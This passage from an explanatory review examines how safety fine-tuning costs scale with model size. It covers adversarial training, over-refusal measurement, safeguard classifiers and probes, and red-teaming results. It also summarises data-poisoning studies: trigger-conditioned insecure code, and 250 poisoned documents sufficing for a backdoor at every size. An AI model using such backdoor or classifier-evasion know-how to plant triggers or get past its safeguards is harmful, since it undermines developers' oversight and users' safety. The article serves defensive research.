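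The results for over-refusal are more consistent. The larger model refused fewer harmless requests in six of the seven comparisons. This could matter as much to a developer as needing fewer examples. If a larger model can learn from more safety data before it starts refusing harmless requests, the best number of safety examples might increase with model size.

Neither study measured how the required number of examples changes with model size. Kim and Kim varied the number only on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Zhang, Loye and colleagues only on the 7-billion-parameter one. Researchers would have to vary both model size and the number of examples, and test with attacked requests, to find out whether, for example, a 32-billion-parameter model needs 500 examples where a 7-billion-parameter one needs 1,000. Howe and colleagues did this for text classifiers.

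A model's earlier training can also matter more than its size. Pham and colleagues gave 100 random safety examples to two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The harm score was 1.80 for the version that had only been pretrained and 0.83 for the version already trained to follow instructions. Llama 2 needed about 300 examples to reach 0.83. A comparison between a small pretrained model and a large instruction-trained one could thus show a threefold reduction in examples that model size did not cause.

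### Safety is harder to measure in small models

An unsafe rate may also not mean the same thing for a small model as for a large one, although comparisons across sizes assume that it does. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found this when they fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on harmless data and collected the models' replies to 1,840 harmful requests. One automatic judge decided whether each reply was harmful, and another decided whether the model had complied or refused.

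The two judges' results agreed more closely as models grew. For the smallest model, harmfulness often fell during fine-tuning while compliance rose. Some disagreement is expected, because a model can answer a harmful request safely without refusing, for example by explaining the dangers. But that would not explain why small models show more of it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suspect that small models write less coherent replies, which the judges handle badly.

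An extreme case supports this explanation. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice science questions, a 4-billion-parameter model answered many harmful requests with a single letter. The first judge flagged many of these meaningless replies as unsafe, and the harmfulness rate rose from 27% to 49%. If small models also produce more nonsense after safety fine-tuning, a judge like this would overstate how many safety examples they need, and therefore how much larger models reduce that number.

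The choice of test can also reverse a conclusion. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics, it became safer on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. Over-refusal rates also depend on the judge's instructions. Kim and Kim scored one model's answers to XSTest under two sets of criteria and got over-refusal rates of 29% and 19%, while human reviewers put the rate at 26%. The ten-point difference between the two sets of criteria is larger than most of the over-refusal differences between the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models.

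## How should a safety fine-tuning budget change as models grow?

A larger model will probably need fewer attacked examples, but whether that saves money depends on how the developer gets them. The saving can be large if people write the attacks. If a program finds them by searching against the model itself, the larger model usually costs more to train because each search step takes more computation. The cost calculations below use invented prices and do not come from any of the papers.

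### When does needing fewer examples save money?

Suppose a model with $N$ parameters needs $n$ examples to reach a robust error target without exceeding a cap on over-refusal. Each example costs $a$ to find or write. Processing it costs $cN$, since computation grows in proportion to model size. The total is

$$C = n\,(a + cN).$$

A model $k$ times larger that needs $s$ times fewer examples costs

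$$C' = \frac ns\,(a + kcN).$$

The computing bill changes by a factor of $k/s$, so it falls only if $s$ exceeds $k$. The human bill changes by a factor of $1/s$ and falls whenever $s$ exceeds 1. If computing makes up a share $r$ of the smaller model's cost per example, the total falls when

$$s > 1 + r(k-1).$$

| Computing's share of the cost per example | Break-even $s$ for a model 10 times larger | Break-even $s$ for a model 100 times larger |
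|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 1.09 | 1.99 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 10.9 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 50.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 |

Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training but more computation, which suggests that $s$ was above 1 and below $k$. For images, the CIFAR-10 scaling law implies an $s$ of 2.6 to 6.9 when a network grows from 30 million to 300 million parameters. If $s$ is 3 for a tenfold larger language model, the total cost falls as long as computing makes up less than about 22% of the smaller model's cost per example.

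The value of $s$ has to come from attacked examples, because the saving on ordinary examples may well be larger. The formula also omits the cost of pretraining, which is far higher than either cost it includes. It can therefore help a developer set a safety budget for a chosen model size, but not choose the size.

### Attacks written by people and attacks found by a program

This example uses models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, with $s=3$. In the first case, red-teamers write 1,000-token attacks for $50 each, and the model trains on each attack three times. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the approximation that processing a token takes about two operations per parameter. Training on a token takes about three times as many. One dollar buys $5\times10^{17}$ operations.

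In the second case, a program finds each attack through a search that takes as much computation as processing a million tokens. Because nobody has to write the examples, the developer can produce many more of them.

| | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| **Written by people:** examples | 1,000 | 333 |
| Writing | $50,000 | $16,700 |
| Computing | $0.25 | $0.84 |
| **Found by search:** examples | 100,000 | 33,300 |
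| Writing | $0 | $0 |
| Computing | $2,800 | $9,300 |

The cost of computing more than triples in both cases. This hardly matters in the first case, and would not matter much more if real training runs cost a thousand times as much, but in the second case computing is the entire cost. A third option is to have a separate language model write the attacks. The cost of writing them then does not depend on the size of the model being trained, so it can be budgeted like human labor.

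But the price of an attack may not stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues paid red-teamers to break several versions of a system of safeguard classifiers. The red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability per 53,000 attempts against the oldest version. Against the newest, they found only one in 198,000 attempts, which took an estimated 1,736 hours. If a larger model is also more robust, and each new attack takes $h$ times as much work to find, the cost of human labor falls only if $s$ exceeds $h$. If $s=3$ and $h$ matches the 3.7-fold rise in attempts per vulnerability between those two versions, that cost would rise by almost a quarter.

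A developer can also reuse the previous model's attacked examples for only the cost of computation, so a larger model saves money only on examples not yet bought. Before ordering more, the developer could train the new model on a quarter, half and all of the old set, and test each version on attacks outside that set. Comparing the resulting curve with the old model's gives an estimate of $s$. Attacks written in ordinary language suit this test better than strings optimized against the old model, which may not work on the new one.

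### More examples or more kinds of attack?

A new kind of attack has a cost of its own, because somebody has to notice it, understand it and collect a few instances. With $m$ kinds of attack and a cost of $F$ for each, the budget becomes

$$C = mF + n\,(a + cN).$$

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how the security company Sangfor updates its guard model, a small separate model that screens requests and replies. People spend about two hours on each new threat, partly to confirm that it is real. Language models then turn 30 or more examples of it into about 4,000 training samples. This works out to less than two seconds of human time per sample, and the total human time would hardly change if the system generated twice as many. In a process like this, a larger model that needs fewer samples saves almost no human work, because the number of threats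 stays the same.

There is good evidence that training on more examples of a known attack helps models resist it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave a guard model one successful example of each of six attack types, then fine-tuned it on variants generated by another language model. Without variants, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average. With 1,000 attempts to generate variants of each type, the rate fell to about 1.3%. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) also found that larger training sets made their safeguard classifiers substantially more robust.

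But more examples of one kind of attack may do little against another. Howe and colleagues found that training on text added at the end of a prompt did not reliably protect any model against text added at the start. Sharma and colleagues report that when they fine-tuned models on successful red-team attacks, what the models learned did not reliably transfer, for example from ordinary text to code. In another experiment, they kept the training data at a quarter of the full amount and transformed it in more ways, such as translation and paraphrase. Robustness generally improved, so variety helped even without more data.

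Peng and colleagues' results suggest the same conclusion. Their best method cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks of the six observed types, but by a factor of only about 15 for altered versions of those types.

Suppose 90% of attacks are of known kinds and succeed 2% of the time, while the other 10% are unfamiliar and succeed half the time, giving an overall success rate of 6.8%. Doubling the examples of known attacks might cut their success rate by a fifth, as the last doubling did in Pham and colleagues' experiment, which would bring the overall rate to 6.4%. Covering half of the unfamiliar attacks equally well would bring it to 4.4%. The difference is greater for an attacker who already knows an unfamiliar method, because more examples of known attacks leave that attacker's success rate at 50%, while broader coverage lowers it if it includes the method.

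So human effort is better used to find new kinds of attack, and computation to generate many variants of each. The case for covering many kinds of attack is probably stronger for larger models. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, larger models kept most of their robustness when the added text moved a short distance from the end of the prompt, so they may need fewer examples of close variants.

### Do larger models also absorb harmful data faster?

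A model that needs fewer examples to learn safe behaviour may also need fewer to learn harmful behaviour. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), using 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on sets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% were harmful. One set contained helpful answers to harmful requests, another contained politically slanted answers, and the third taught the model to write insecure code only when the prompt gave a certain year.

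Larger models picked up more of the unwanted behaviour. After five passes through the data, the trend was statistically significant for the first two sets ($p=0.001$ and $p=0.022$) but not for the third ($p=0.129$). If the regression used natural logarithms, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 0.15 to the 0-to-1 harmfulness score on the first set.

The Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend, with larger versions learning less of the harmful behaviour. Bowen and colleagues suggest that its smallest version may be unusually vulnerable. They leave open why the other families became more vulnerable with size. Larger models may learn everything from fewer examples, or their safety training may be easier to remove. Comparing how quickly the same models learn harmless behaviour would help distinguish between these explanations.

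In either case, a larger model needs a cleaner dataset. Suppose that $s$ is also 3 for harmful examples, and that a small model can tolerate 90 of them. The larger model can then tolerate only 30. If the developer also cuts the safety dataset to a third, the tolerable share of harmful examples stays the same. But a general fine-tuning dataset usually does not shrink as models grow, so the tolerable share of harmful examples in it falls to a third, and the cost of checking the data goes up.

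Pretraining data is harder to check because there is so much of it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model's data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

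The number of poisoned documents needed was therefore nearly constant across model sizes. This is compatible with the trend that Bowen and colleagues found, because they kept the clean data fixed, while Souly and colleagues increased it with model size. However, Souly and colleagues also tried halving and doubling the clean data for their two smaller models, and this made little difference. In that range, neither dilution nor model size seems to have mattered much.

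For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Developers therefore can't rely on a growing dataset to dilute a fixed number of poisoned documents, and must search far more text to find them. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-3.5 Turbo on data that taught them to answer harmful requests after a trigger. They again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, but they did not compare models of different sizes in these experiments. In pretraining, further training on clean data weakened a similar backdoor, though how much depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in.

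Fine-tuning can also weaken safety training when nobody intends harm. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, Heimann and Jacob (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics. Its refusals of harmful requests fell from 95.5% to 81.0%, and its refusals of harmless requests fell from 19.8% to 7.3%, so most of the change was a general drop in refusals. The gap between the two rates, which measures how well the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, narrowed by only two percentage points.

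Changing the training loss recovered about a third of the lost refusals without any safety examples. Each solution consists of a long chain of reasoning and a short final answer, and ordinary fine-tuning gives the answer only about 5% of the weight. When Heimann and Jacob weighted the two parts equally, refusals of harmful requests rose to 85.7%, and accuracy in mathematics fell by only one point. The damage also depended on the data and the model. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model still refused 97.8% of harmful requests after the mathematics training, but only 49.6% after training on general instructions.

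Both models had 3 billion parameters, so the experiments do not show whether larger models lose safety faster. Based on the results, a developer should budget for a safety test after every round of fine-tuning, and often for some repair. The repair can reuse existing safety examples, so it adds more to computing costs than to labor costs.

### Safeguard classifiers with their own budget

A developer can put a smaller classifier in front of the main model instead of relying entirely on the main model's training. The number of examples needed then depends on the classifier, so it does not have to change when the main model grows. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic built such a system from a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. Language models used the list to generate harmful and harmless conversations, which other programs translated, paraphrased and disguised.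 One classifier learned to check requests and another to check replies.

In automated tests on chemical-weapons requests, the classifiers cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to under 5%. They raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and inference compute by 23.7%. An earlier prototype resisted more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming, for which Anthropic paid $95,000, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

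Sharma and colleagues found that robustness rose with the size of the classifier and, separately, with the amount of training data. The size experiment used a fixed amount of data and the data experiment used a single model, so the results do not show how many fewer training examples a larger classifier needs.

The main expense moves from training to use. If running the main model costs $1 million a month, a classifier with a 23.7% overhead adds $237,000 every month, while the thousand written attacks in the earlier example cost $50,000 once. The percentage shrinks if the main model grows and the classifier does not, falling to about 2.4% for a main model ten times larger. But a small classifier may miss a disguised attack that a much larger model can interpret, so the classifier may have to grow as well.

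Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the system's two classifiers with one that reads each reply together with the request. This made disguised content easier to recognize but increased computation by half. To reduce computation, they then added a lighter classifier that checks all traffic and passes only suspicious conversations to the heavier one. In the final version, the first check uses a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the main model's internal activations, which the model has to compute anyway.

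| System | Computation relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage system with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

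Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, and compares its refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier system's 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the new architecture explains little of that improvement. Red-teamers also found too few vulnerabilities to rank the systems in the last three rows by robustness. At the second row's rate, about two vulnerabilities would be expected in 198,000 attempts, and the red-teamers found one.

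Probes suit large models especially well. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe's computation grows with the number of layers times their width, whereas the number of parameters grows roughly with the number of layers times the square of their width, so the probe takes a shrinking share of the total computation as models grow. The probe also needed only about a quarter of the training data, and more examples did not improve it. The developer has to train a new probe for each main model but can reuse the same written rules to generate the data.

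The main model can also be trained to reason about written rules before it answers. The safety-checklist answers of Zhang, Loye and colleagues are a simple version of this, and they stopped nearly all the attacks in the tests at both model sizes. Another language model can generate such answers, which keeps labor costs low. But every change to the rules requires retraining the main model instead of a small classifier, and the reasoning adds computation to each reply.

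### Keeping a reserve for new attacks

No training set covers every future attack, so part of the budget has to go to updates after release. Small guard models make this practical. Sangfor's has 1.7 billion parameters, and Ming and colleagues report that updating it for a new threat takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the earlier manual process. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without people taking over. At about two hours of human work per threat, that comes to roughly 15 hours a month, plus whatever the fifteenth threat required.

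The updated model outperformed guard models with up to 9 billion parameters on six new threats. The larger models had not been updated, so recent, relevant examples helped more than a fivefold difference in size. The system also chooses training examples based on the current model's mistakes. If the model blocks too many harmless requests about a new topic, for instance, the next batch focuses on that kind of mistake.

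The training method affects how quickly a guard model adapts. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard model that detects unfamiliar requests and keeps learning from them. The model reached its best defence against a new attack after a median of two update steps, compared with four for the widely used LlamaGuard, although the hardest attacks took 38 and 44 steps.

Updating does not help against the first successful attacks, because the developer has to see them before responding. Peng and colleagues therefore consider rapid response most suitable when each failure does little harm, or when an attacker needs access over a long period. If a single answer could cause great harm, the developer has to pay for broad coverage and safeguard classifiers before release, even if ordinary safety training is cheaper for a larger model.
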